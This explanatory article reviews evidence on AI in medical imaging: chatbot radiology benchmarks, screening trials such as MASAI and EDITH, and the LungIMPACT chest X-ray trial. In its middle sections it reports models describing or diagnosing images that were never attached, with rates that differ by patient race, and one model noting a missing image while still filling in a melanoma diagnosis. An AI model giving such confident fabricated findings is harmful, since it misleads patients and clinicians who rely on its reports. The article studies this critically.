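The best-known source for chatbots' success rate is the Indian group's series of tests. For the first version, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) collected difficult cases from radiologists at several institutions. Two experienced radiologists selected 50 that each had one clear diagnosis, identifiable from a single image without any medical history. Four radiologists, four trainees and five chatbots each had to name the most specific diagnosis they could. An exact match earned one point and a partly correct answer half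 a point.

| Scans | Radiologists | Trainees | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray (13) | 89% | 53% | 31% | 22% |
| CT (24) | 79% | 57% | 22% | 29% |
| MRI (13) | 98% | 58% | 45% | 35% |
| All 50, as published | 83% | 45% | 30% | 29% |

OpenAI's o3 scored 23 percent overall, Grok-4 12 percent and Claude Opus 4.1 just 1 percent.

The trainees' figures don't add up. Their published total of 45 percent is lower than their score on every type of scan, which is impossible for an average. Weighting the three scores by the number of cases gives 56 percent. (The same calculation gives 87 percent for the radiologists and confirms the totals for GPT-5 and Gemini.)

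In November 2025 the group ran Google's new Gemini 3.0 Pro on the same 50 cases. It scored 51 percent through the ordinary web interface and averaged 57 percent over three runs through the programming interface. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, announced that a general-purpose model had beaten trainees for the first time. Whether it did depends on which trainee score is correct. If the trainees scored 45 percent, the model beat them, but if they scored 56 percent, the two were about level. The best AI score had risen by more than 20 percentage points in about two months.

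Some of GPT-5's errors in version 1 began when it misread the image. One X-ray showed a ureterocele, a swelling where the tube from the kidney enters the bladder. GPT-5 missed it, described multiple cysts in kidneys that looked normal, and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease. On another X-ray, it correctly listed signs of overinflated lungs but concluded that the chest was normal.

Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high increased its average response time from 10 to 66 seconds, but accuracy rose only from 25 to 26 percent. Newer models still have a similar weakness outside medicine. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these questions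 than with text.

### Confidence and the option to say "I don't know"

In version 1, the models had to give a diagnosis and nothing else, so a confident answer couldn't be distinguished from a guess. In RadLE 2.0, the model rates its confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a correct answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero.

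With 200 cases and a maximum of 2,000 points, each case is worth up to 10. Suppose two chatbots both diagnose 120 cases correctly with full confidence. The first gives wrong answers with full confidence in the other 80, so it scores 1,200 − 800 = 400. The second answers "I don't know" in 60 of the other 80 and gives wrong answers with full confidence in 20, so it scores 1,200 − 200 = 1,000.

Claude Fable 5 scored highest among the models, at 758. Gemini 3 Pro made the most correct diagnoses of any model, nearly as many as the radiologists, but did less well when the scoring took confidence into account. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did best on a separate measure of how well a model hands uncertain cases to a human. Models with downloadable weights and models trained specifically for medicine tended to answer almost every case and were often confidently wrong. Several models would have scored much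 better by answering less often.

These results don't cover the newest models, and the jump between GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro suggests that scores can go out of date within months.

On RadLE 2.0, the radiologists scored well above the chatbots but still earned slightly less than half of the available points. Physicians can be overconfident too. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Gueta, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, describes a study in which professionals correctly diagnosed only about 37 percent of difficult X-rays while remaining very confident.

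*Answer or Defer?* (2026) tested whether chatbots could handle only the scans on which they report high confidence, leaving the others to a radiologist. Eight models had to decide whether slices of brain MRI showed a tumour. The researchers found no confidence cut-off, for any model, that would keep the error rate among accepted answers to 5 percent. When they allowed 10 percent errors, they could accept answers from Google's Gemma-4-12B for about a quarter of the slices.

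The models' confidence depended more on which answer they gave than on whether it was right. In all eight models, the relationship between confidence and accuracy reversed between patients with brain tumours and healthy volunteers. This would happen, for example, if a model reported 90 percent confidence whenever it answered "tumour" and 70 percent whenever it answered "no tumour". Its more confident answers would all be correct for the patients and all wrong for the healthy volunteers. A hospital that checked a chatbot's confidence only on sick patients could therefore be badly misled.

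Developers can train models to give better confidence estimates. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) trained a model to attach a confidence level to a whole report or to each sentence, so that a radiologist can check the doubtful parts first. The team compared these estimates with three raters' judgements, but on only 50 reports.

### What hard cases can and can't show

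The format of a test can greatly affect a model's score. *Item-Level Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models in Neuroradiology* (2026) used 106 multiple-choice questions with images of the brain and nervous system. Expert neuroradiologists answered 91.5 percent correctly, compared with about 68 percent for GPT-5 and 70 percent for Gemini 2.5. The models did as well as or better than radiology residents in some comparisons. On RadLE, which had no answer choices, GPT-5 scored 30 percent. Choosing from a list is easier than naming a rare disease unaided, but the two tests also used different cases, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

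OpenAI's o1 correctly answered 59 percent of the Case of the Day questions from a 2024 radiology conference, about as many as two senior radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day*. But its successor, o3, scored 23 percent on RadLE.

The neuroradiology researchers also ran the models repeatedly and found that higher average accuracy did not always mean more consistent answers. A chatbot can get the same share of questions right on each run but get different ones right, so it could read the same scan correctly on one run and incorrectly on another.

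RadLE's cases are difficult, so a chatbot may do considerably better on an ordinary broken wrist or pneumonia. In other respects, the test is easier than a radiologist's normal work. Every image in version 1 had a diagnosis to find, and two radiologists had confirmed that the image was sufficient to make it. In a clinic, the reader must search the whole examination, and many patients have nothing wrong. Because the test included no healthy people, its scores can't measure specificity, the share of healthy people a chatbot would correctly identify as healthy. The human readers also worked under artificial conditions, without medical histories or earlier scans.

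When a study compares AI with only a few radiologists, the result also depends on which radiologists are chosen. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), three board-certified radiologists read the same 80 difficult chest X-rays, all of which showed an abnormality. They detected 81, 74 and 59 percent of the abnormalities. An AI system that detected 70 percent would have done better than one radiologist and worse than the other two.

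### Diagnoses without a scan

A chatbot can sometimes give the right answer without using the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images without attaching any. Across 20 subjects, the models described details of the missing images more than 60 percent of the time on average, with no sign of doubt. With extra instructions that researchers often use in tests, most models did so 90 to 100 percent of the time. When the team repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, including chest X-rays and brain MRIs, it reported disease more often than normal results.

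This behaviour can also inflate test scores. When the researchers removed the images from six widely used sets of image questions, three of them medical, four leading models kept an average of 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy. The team then trained a small text-only model on the written questions from a large chest X-ray test. On new questions from that test, it outscored the leading chatbots and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. It had never processed an X-ray, but had learned patterns in the questions and answers. A chatbot that beats radiologists on such a test may also be relying on these patterns. Its fluent explanation can persuade physicians as well as patients, but does not reliably show whether it used the image.

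High marks on written medical exams don't show that a chatbot can read medical images. In *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026), a GPT-6 model correctly answered 98 percent of text-only questions from a US medical licensing exam. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, 2026) found that the best of 12 model set-ups scored 94.8 percent on Spain's entrance exams for specialist training. But across all the set-ups, the odds of a correct answer were about two-thirds lower on questions with an image. For a model that gets 95 percent of the other questions right, that would mean about 86 percent on the image questions.

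Newer models differ widely in how they respond to a missing scan. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) gave three models a patient's age, sex and race, told them a scan was attached when none was, and asked for a diagnosis. For chest X-rays, GPT-5.4 invented a diagnosis for 64 percent of the Black patients, 55 percent of the white patients and 34 percent of those described as brown. When the prompt gave no personal details, it did so 11 percent of the time. For a 32-year-old Black man, it named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, in 77 of 100 attempts. When asked about a missing brain MRI of a 65-year-old white man, it named glioma, a type of brain tumour, in 63 of 100.

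Claude Opus 4.7 never gave a diagnosis for a missing brain MRI. For missing chest X-rays, it gave a diagnosis only for young Black patients, in 43 of 100 attempts for the man and 13 of 100 for the woman. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never invented a diagnosis. Vohra points out that sarcoidosis is more common among Black Americans, so the models may be repeating real disease statistics, but those statistics can't show what is on a particular patient's scan. The prompt wrongly stated that there was an attachment, so these rates may not apply when a user forgets to upload the file.

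In a related test with skin moles, Claude often acknowledged in its explanation that the image was missing but still entered melanoma in the diagnosis field. A person who read the explanation might notice the problem, but hospital software that copied only the diagnosis field would leave the explanation out.

Training can reduce these errors. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), researchers trained ten models to give no diagnosis when the image was blank or did not match the question. The rate of invented answers fell from 45–88 percent to 3–18 percent. The models stopped describing blank images, and most of the remaining errors involved a mismatched image of the same general kind, such as another patient's scan. But the models also began to decline some valid scans.

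## Does AI support improve breast cancer screening?

With specialised AI, radiologists can find more breast cancers while doing fewer readings. The best evidence is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish randomised trial of more than 100,000 women. Radiologists in the AI group found 29 percent more cancers and did 44 percent fewer readings. The trial was too small to confirm the 12 percent fall in interval cancers that news reports credited to AI, and its published results do not cover deaths.

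### How the MASAI trial worked

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a team led from Lund University randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI support. The women came for routine screening at four sites in southwest Sweden, and half of them were under 54. The researchers excluded 19 women from the analysis, which left 53,043 in the AI group and 52,872 in the control group.

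The control group received standard double reading without AI. In the AI group, the Dutch product Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

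The AI therefore did two jobs, triage and detection support, and the trial can't show how much each contributed. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*) that her team is now running the same software on the control group's mammograms, to compare how radiologists with and without AI handled scans with similar scores. Radiologists with AI may have missed fewer cancers on high-scoring scans, raised fewer false alarms on low-scoring ones, or both.

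### More cancers found, with fewer readings

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds two years of follow-up. The table combines their results. Its last column gives the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. If that range includes 1, the result is compatible with no difference.

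| | AI group | Control group | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | |

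Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and double reading found 5.0, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. It took a large trial to establish this. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 with double reading, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

Radiologists with AI support found the additional cancers with few extra false alarms. The AI group had 83 more recalls than the control group, but only seven more recalls of women without cancer. About 30 percent of recalled women in the AI group had cancer, compared with about 26 percent in the control group. This is better than the accuracy of AI alone would suggest. In the NHS data collected by Kelly and colleagues, Google's system found more cancers than double reading but would have recalled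 many more women. In MASAI, radiologists could dismiss the software's false alarms before recalling anyone.

The workload fell because most mammograms needed only one reader. Radiologists did about 1.15 readings per woman in the AI group and 2.07 in the control group. The time saved could be smaller or larger than this 44 percent drop in readings. For example, a radiologist may take longer over a mammogram that no colleague will check, or over one with several marks to consider.

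### Did interval cancers fall?

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

Over two years, doctors diagnosed interval cancers in 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which carries the press announcement from *The Lancet*, describes this as a 12 percent reduction. That percentage is correct, but the difference is 11 women out of more than 100,000. If both groups had received identical care, chance would have produced a gap at least that large about 41 percent of the time (p = 0.41).

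The trial does not show that AI support reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18. AI support may have cut interval cancers by about a third, made no difference, or raised them by as much as 18 percent. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a best estimate of 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women screened, with a plausible range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

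#### What "non-inferior" means

The researchers designed MASAI to show that AI support was non-inferior to double reading, meaning not worse by more than a preset margin, rather than to prove a reduction. Such a test makes sense when the new method has some other advantage. In MASAI, AI support required far fewer readings, and the researchers wanted to know whether it would also lead to more missed cancers.

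The trial's margin was 20 percent. The control group had 93 interval cancers, so a true rate equivalent to about 112 in the AI group would still have counted as acceptable. To pass, the trial had to show that the true rate was probably below that limit, which meant the upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates had to be under 1.20. It was 1.18, so with only a few more interval cancers in the AI group, the trial would have failed the test, even though the AI group would still have had fewer than the control group.

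This is good evidence that a screening programme can drop most second readings without a large rise in interval cancers, but it doesn't rule out a small rise. Calling the result "non-inferior" means treating an increase of up to a fifth as tolerable, though a woman whose cancer the programme missed might disagree.

A larger fall would have been difficult to achieve, because many interval cancers can't be seen on the earlier mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists found visible signs of cancer in 37, or 31 percent. If the same share applied in Sweden, humans reading every mammogram perfectly would have prevented about 29 of the control group's 93 interval cancers. Even that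 improvement would only just have been statistically significant in a trial of MASAI's size.

MRI is a useful comparison because it can show tumours that a mammogram doesn't. In the Dutch DENSE trial, inviting women with very dense breasts for an additional MRI halved interval cancers, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*.

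#### Were there fewer aggressive cancers?

The press announcement also said that women in the AI group were less likely to have aggressive or advanced cancers in the two years after screening. It cited invasive cancers (those that have spread into the surrounding tissue), large cancers, and subtypes other than luminal A, which is usually the slowest-growing. Gommers and colleagues reported these counts "descriptively", without testing whether the differences could be due to chance. The table below gives rough confidence intervals for the three subgroups, calculated from the counts. The same method reproduces the published confidence interval for all interval cancers.

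| Interval cancers | AI group | Control group | Reduction | 95% confidence interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82 | 93 | 12% | 0.65–1.18 |
| Invasive | 75 | 89 | 16% | 0.62–1.14 |
| Large (usually over 2 cm) | 38 | 48 | 21% | 0.52–1.21 |
| Subtypes other than luminal A | 43 | 59 | 27% | 0.49–1.08 |

All four intervals include 1, so chance could explain each reduction. It is mildly encouraging that all four figures are reductions, but they aren't independent, because the same large invasive tumour can be counted in every row. The 27 percent reduction is a difference of 16 women. Lång said that earlier detection "led to fewer aggressive or advanced cancers diagnosed in between screenings", but these numbers are too weak to support that claim, though a larger trial might.

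### Why finding more cancers may not save more lives

Randomised trials have shown that mammography screening reduces deaths from breast cancer, which is a good reason to hope that finding more cancers will reduce deaths further. But the benefit depends on which additional cancers the AI helps to find, and detection can rise in two ways while deaths stay the same.

One reason higher detection may not save lives is overdiagnosis. Suppose that ordinary double reading finds 50 cancers among 10,000 women, and that 10 of those women eventually die of the disease. In a similar group of 10,000, AI-supported reading finds 64 cancers, but the additional 14 would never have caused symptoms, so those women are treated unnecessarily. Detection has risen by 28 percent, about as much as in MASAI, yet 10 women still die. The death rate among diagnosed women falls from 20 to 16 percent only because the total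 now includes the 14 women with harmless cancers.

The other is lead time, the period by which screening brings a diagnosis forward. Suppose ten women have a dangerous cancer, and four of them will die of it in 2032 whatever their doctors do. If ordinary screening finds the cancers in 2028, the four die four years after diagnosis, and five-year survival is 60 percent. If AI helps to find the same cancers in 2026, five-year survival is 100 percent, because the four women still die in 2032 but that is now six years after diagnosis. Lead-time bias is the mistake of taking the higher survival rate to mean that the women lived longer.

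#### The 65 additional cancers

MASAI's figures are consistent with both effects. The trial assigned women to the groups at random, so about the same number in each should have had breast cancer. But by the end of the two years, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group (338 at screening and 82 afterwards) and 355 in the control group (262 and 93). If the 76 additional cancers found at screening had all been interval cancers caught sooner, there would have been about 76 fewer afterwards, but there were 11 fewer.

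That leaves a surplus of 65 cancers. Chance may explain some of them, but probably not all. Others may be cancers that women in the control group also had but that would not be found until the next screening or later. If early treatment works better for those, the women in the AI group benefited. The rest may be overdiagnosed. Two years of follow-up can't separate these possibilities.

The surplus also affects the sensitivity figures. The trial calculated sensitivity as the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening found, which was 338 of 420 in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the control group. Every additional cancer found at screening raises this share, even if it would never have harmed anyone. If the AI group had still had 338 cancers found at screening but as many interval cancers as the control group (93), its sensitivity would have been 78.4 percent, compared with the control group's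 73.8 percent. So about two-thirds of the improvement in sensitivity would have appeared without any fall in interval cancers.

#### The researchers' reply

Hernström and colleagues argue, based on the types of cancer found, that most of the additional cancers mattered. Screening found 53 more invasive cancers in the AI group, mainly small tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, the stage at which doctors most want to find them. It also found 23 more in situ cancers, in which the abnormal cells have not broken out of the milk ducts or glands where they began. Overdiagnosis is a particular worry with these because some never become invasive. But about half of the 23 were high-grade, the kind most likely to progress, and there was no increase in the lowest grade.

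An expert panel agreed in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that the small invasive tumours were a sign of "genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis".

The reply is somewhat persuasive, since a programme that was mainly finding harmless disease would probably have found more low-grade in situ cancers. But early detection and overdiagnosis both produce small tumours that haven't spread. Only 21 of the 53 additional invasive cancers belonged to the faster-growing subtypes, so most of the others were probably luminal A. Many luminal A cancers need treatment, but as a group they are the invasive cancers for which finding the tumour two years earlier is least likely to matter.

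The next screening round should provide better evidence. If AI mostly brought diagnoses forward, the AI group should have fewer cancers than the control group at that round, because radiologists will already have found them. If the additional cancers were mostly overdiagnosed, the control group's total will remain lower unless later screening detects the same harmless tumours. Lång told Allegretto that the team plans to study the next round and the longer-term rate of advanced cancers.

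A trial of MASAI's size could hardly show whether AI support prevents more deaths, the outcome that would settle whether it improves screening. The UK screens about 2.1 million women a year and prevents about 1,300 deaths by doing so, according to University of Cambridge figures cited in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (Zhang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. At that rate, screening the 53,000 women in MASAI's AI group would prevent about 33 deaths. If AI made screening a tenth more effective, it would prevent about three more, far too few to tell apart from chance.

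### Would the result hold elsewhere?

MASAI tested one AI product with one type of mammography machine in one country. Its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and less experienced readers might follow the software's marks too readily or be worse at dismissing its false alarms. The researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity. Sweden also recalls few women. The control group's recall rate was 1.9 percent, about half the rate for double reading in Kelly and colleagues' NHS data, so AI might affect recalls differently in a British clinic.

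The software has also changed since MASAI, which used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions* compared that version with version 2.1 on stored mammograms with known outcomes. The older version gave the top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5 percent. Under MASAI's rule, about one in eight of those cancers would have gone to a single reader with the older version, and about one in fifteen with the newer one. But the two versions gave the top score to almost the same share of interval cancers, 45.0 and 44.5 percent. An upgrade might therefore make triage safer without helping much to find the cancers that screening now misses.

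Several screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, largely because they are short of radiologists, according to ScienceBlog. ScienceBlog also describes an alternative, tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a partly three-dimensional image. In an earlier trial at the same Swedish site as MASAI, tomosynthesis had similar sensitivity and a similar interval cancer rate to AI-supported mammography, but it led to more recalls and used more resources. This comparison is only a rough guide because women were not randomly assigned to the two methods.

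### Other randomised trials

According to Allegretto, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening with reported results as of January 2026. Non-randomised studies, including those by Eisemann and colleagues in Germany and de Vries and colleagues in Aberdeen, provide weaker evidence from other countries and products.

ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish randomised trial, used AI to choose which women should have an additional MRI. It tests whether AI can identify the women who need a better scan, not whether it helps radiologists read mammograms.

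The closest match to MASAI is the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway*, which compares AI plus radiologists with independent reading by two radiologists. According to a copy of its registry entry on the website Syfrah, the trial has a target of 150,000 women, and one or two radiologists read each mammogram in the AI group. The main outcome is the number of cancers found, which the trial aims to show is no lower with AI support. Australia also has a randomised trial under way.

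| Trial | Planned or actual size | What AI does | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI (Sweden) | 105,934 women | Sends scans to one or two readers and marks suspicious areas | Interval cancers |
| AIMS Norway | 150,000 women | Supports one or two readers | Cancers found |
| EDITH (UK) | 660,000 women | Replaces the second reader, or sends scans to one or two readers | Cancers found and recalls |
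| PRISM (US) | Hundreds of thousands of mammograms | Assists a single reader | Cancer detection and recalls |

#### EDITH in the United Kingdom

EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) will be much larger than MASAI. The Department of Health and Social Care (2025) announced it in February 2025, and the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that it was expected to start that April. Recruitment did not begin until November 2026, in Cambridgeshire. *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (*The Cancer Letter*, 2026) calls it the world's largest study of its kind.

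ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), the trial's registry entry, describes a plan to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres. The trial will randomly assign each clinic day, and all the women who attend that day, to one of three arms. The control arm receives ordinary double reading. In the second arm, AI replaces the second reader and looks for cancers that the human reader may have missed. In the third, AI reads first, then low-risk mammograms go to one expert and high-risk ones to two, much as in MASAI. Mammograms with a very high score always go to arbitration. At least one human reads every mammogram in all three arms.

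The trial should fill several gaps that MASAI left. Each centre will use one AI tool, allocated at random from several approved products. Towards the end, researchers will compare the products on stored mammograms and check their accuracy by ethnicity, age, breast density, deprivation and type of X-ray machine. They will also count the mammograms that AI fails to read, such as those of women with breast implants.

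EDITH's main outcomes are cancer detection and recall. The researchers would consider one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women a meaningful gain, a figure they took from MASAI. They will accept up to two additional recalls per 1,000. MASAI's best estimate was 1.5 additional recalls per 1,000, but a rough calculation from its counts suggests the true figure could plausibly be as high as about 3, so MASAI was too small to rule out an increase above EDITH's limit.

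EDITH is expected to finish recruiting in November 2028 and end in July 2029, according to its registry entry, though recruitment began about six months later than planned. The researchers will do the main analysis before they have data on interval cancers. They will do a final analysis once the women have had another screening round or more than three years of follow-up. For the last women to join, that will be late 2031 at the earliest. British women wait three years between screenings, so more interval cancers will have time to appear than in Sweden. With about 220,000 women in each arm, EDITH also has a much better chance of showing whether AI reduces interval cancers.

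In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment but warned that the trial would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

#### PRISM in the United States

PRISM, a large American trial, will test whether AI helps a radiologist working without a second reader, since one radiologist usually reads each mammogram in the United States. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence*, the trial will randomly assign hundreds of thousands of mammograms to a radiologist working alone or a radiologist using Transpara, the product used in MASAI. Seven academic medical centres are taking part.

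PRISM will measure cancer detection and recalls, and will use surveys and focus groups to learn how much patients and radiologists trust the software. *U.S. Launches First Large Randomized Trial of AI in Mammography Screening*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, describes it as a two-year study of roughly 400,000 mammograms, but UCLA Health's announcement gives no date for results. Only one radiologist reads each mammogram in this setting, so any benefit from AI will have to come from better decisions by that radiologist, not from fewer second readings.

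## Outside breast screening, do patients fare better when AI reads their scans?

Researchers have not yet shown that they do. The most encouraging result comes from China, where stroke patients had fewer new strokes and other vascular events at hospitals that used an AI system, but the system also gave treatment advice. In an English trial of more than 93,000 chest X-rays, AI brought reports forward by about 13 hours, but patients with lung cancer waited about as long for their diagnosis with AI as without it.

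Randomised trials of this kind are rare. Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging*, reviewed 38 studies of AI in everyday use, only one of which was randomised. They rated 32 of the other 37 at serious or critical risk of bias.

### Faster chest X-ray reports, but no faster cancer diagnosis

In England, a patient with possible lung cancer often has a chest X-ray first. If it looks suspicious, national guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours, preferably on the same day, but hospitals often take much longer. In April 2025, the median wait was two days for the report on an X-ray ordered by a GP and 15 days for a chest CT. Software that moves suspicious X-rays to the front of the reporting queue might shorten the wait for the patients who most need a scan.

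*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the LungIMPACT trial, which tested this idea at five NHS trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals, between July 2023 and December 2024. The trial used qXR, a program from the Indian company Qure.ai that looks for 29 types of abnormality. Prioritisation was randomly switched on or off at each site each weekday. When it was on, the software alerted the reporting team to every X-ray it rated abnormal so that someone could read it immediately.

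The researchers analysed 93,326 X-rays from 86,945 patients, 558 of whom turned out to have lung cancer.

| Median time from X-ray to | Prioritisation on | Prioritisation off |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| CT scan (all scans) | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT scan (scans within 14 days only) | 8 days | 8 days |
| Urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
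| Start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. The cancers were at similar stages in the two groups, and no single trust had a significant difference in time to CT or diagnosis.

The table seems to show patients getting their diagnosis before their CT scan, because the 53-day figure includes all later CTs for any reason, such as an emergency department visit months afterwards. The researchers therefore also looked at scans within 14 days, which were more likely to result from the X-ray.

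The trial makes a large benefit from prioritisation unlikely but can't exclude a gain of a few days, because the confidence interval runs from a diagnosis about eight days sooner to one seven days later. Woznitza and colleagues' claim that the trial showed "conclusively" that prioritisation had no impact on time to diagnosis is therefore a little too strong.

The share of patients who had a CT within 14 days also slightly favoured prioritisation, at 3.4 percent (1,452 of 42,833) on days when it was on and 3.0 percent (1,314 of 44,112) on days when it was off. The median waits can't show this difference because they include only patients who had a scan in that period. A simple calculation suggests that chance would rarely produce this gap, but it ignores that the trial randomised days rather than patients. Even if the gap is real, it did not lead to measurably earlier diagnoses.

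#### The bottleneck after the report

The 13 hours saved on the report are about 1 percent of the 46 days that patients typically waited for a lung cancer diagnosis. After the report, a patient may still need a CT scan, a clinic appointment and a biopsy, each with its own queue, and the software reordered only the queue for reports.

Suppose a hospital can do 20 chest CTs a day and 300 patients are waiting, so a new patient will wait 15 days. If the X-ray report arrives half a day earlier, the patient joins the CT queue half a day earlier, but the queue is just as long. In LungIMPACT, 88 CT scans took place on the same day as the X-ray with prioritisation and 84 without it. Within the 72-hour target, there were 241 scans with prioritisation and 236 without it.

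An earlier randomised trial by some of the same researchers, which did not use AI, sped up both the reading of X-rays and the next step. Radiographers, the staff who take X-rays and in Britain sometimes report them, read each X-ray immediately and sent patients with suspicious results for a CT the same day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 to 32 days, although the trial included only 49 cancers, too few to measure the benefit precisely. Its patients could go straight to the scanner, whereas a patient whose report arrives after 34 hours has usually gone home and needs another appointment.

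Some hospitals changed later steps in care when they introduced AI. Woznitza and colleagues describe an NHS trust where the time from X-ray to CT fell from 6 days to 3.6 after AI was introduced. The trust had also extensively redesigned its care pathway, so the AI may have contributed little. In a Scottish evaluation, the average time to treatment was 51 days with AI and 58 without, but the hospital had also added a radiologist, administrative support and a member of staff to guide patients through their tests.

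In LungIMPACT, AI software analysed every X-ray in both groups, and the people writing the reports could see its marks whether prioritisation was on or off. The trial therefore tested whether moving an X-ray up the queue helps patients, not whether the marks help readers find more cancers. Woznitza and colleagues suspect that a comparison with no AI would not have shown a meaningful difference either, but the trial had no group without AI to support this.

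### What happened when the AI and the report differed

The AI and the written report differed on at least one finding in 28,261 X-rays, or 30.3 percent. Experienced radiologists and reporting radiographers reviewed 26,505 of these. The team left out the other 1,756 because the disagreements were less serious and it had capped reviews for common findings.

The paper's abstract puts the number of cases with "actionable findings" at 6,750, or 23.9 percent of the disagreements. The paper's own table gives a lower number:

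| Reviewers' recommendation | X-rays |
|---|---|
| Suspected lung cancer, refer for CT | 672 |
| Lung nodule requiring CT | 559 |
| Suspected other cancer | 52 |
| Other chest finding, refer to a lung specialist | 488 |
| Finding outside the chest, refer to a hospital | 146 |
| Finding for the GP to deal with | 3,077 |
| Total requiring action | 4,994 |
| No actionable finding | 21,511 |

The correct figure appears to be 4,994, or 18.8 percent of the X-rays reviewed. The abstract's count of actionable X-rays is exactly 1,756 higher, so it seems to include the X-rays that nobody reviewed.

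Even the lower figure doesn't measure how many problems the AI caught and the radiologist missed. If both noticed a suspicious mass but only the AI marked an enlarged heart, the X-ray would count as a disagreement, and the reviewers could still recommend a CT because of the mass. The reviewers may also have agreed with the radiologist about a finding that the AI missed.

The paper also reports that the AI had a sensitivity of 79 percent and a specificity of 78 percent for lung nodules. These figures cover only the X-rays on which the AI and the report disagreed about something. They exclude the other 65,065, which probably include most of the easy cases. If the AI and the report were right to agree that nearly all of those showed no nodule, the AI's specificity across all the X-rays would be about 94 percent. The published figures therefore can't be compared with accuracy figures from ordinary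 groups of patients.

#### The cancers

For the 558 patients with lung cancer, the researchers also compared the AI's overall classification of the X-ray as normal or abnormal with the one in the report.

| Report | AI | Patients with cancer | Median time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 days |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 days |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 days |
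| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 days |

Fifty-three cancers followed an X-ray that only the AI classed as abnormal, and 22 followed one that only the radiologist or radiographer did. An X-ray counted as abnormal if it had any abnormality, so the AI may not have detected all 53 cancers. For example, it may have marked an enlarged heart in a patient whose tumour it did not detect. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few cases in which the human reader had definitely made an error.

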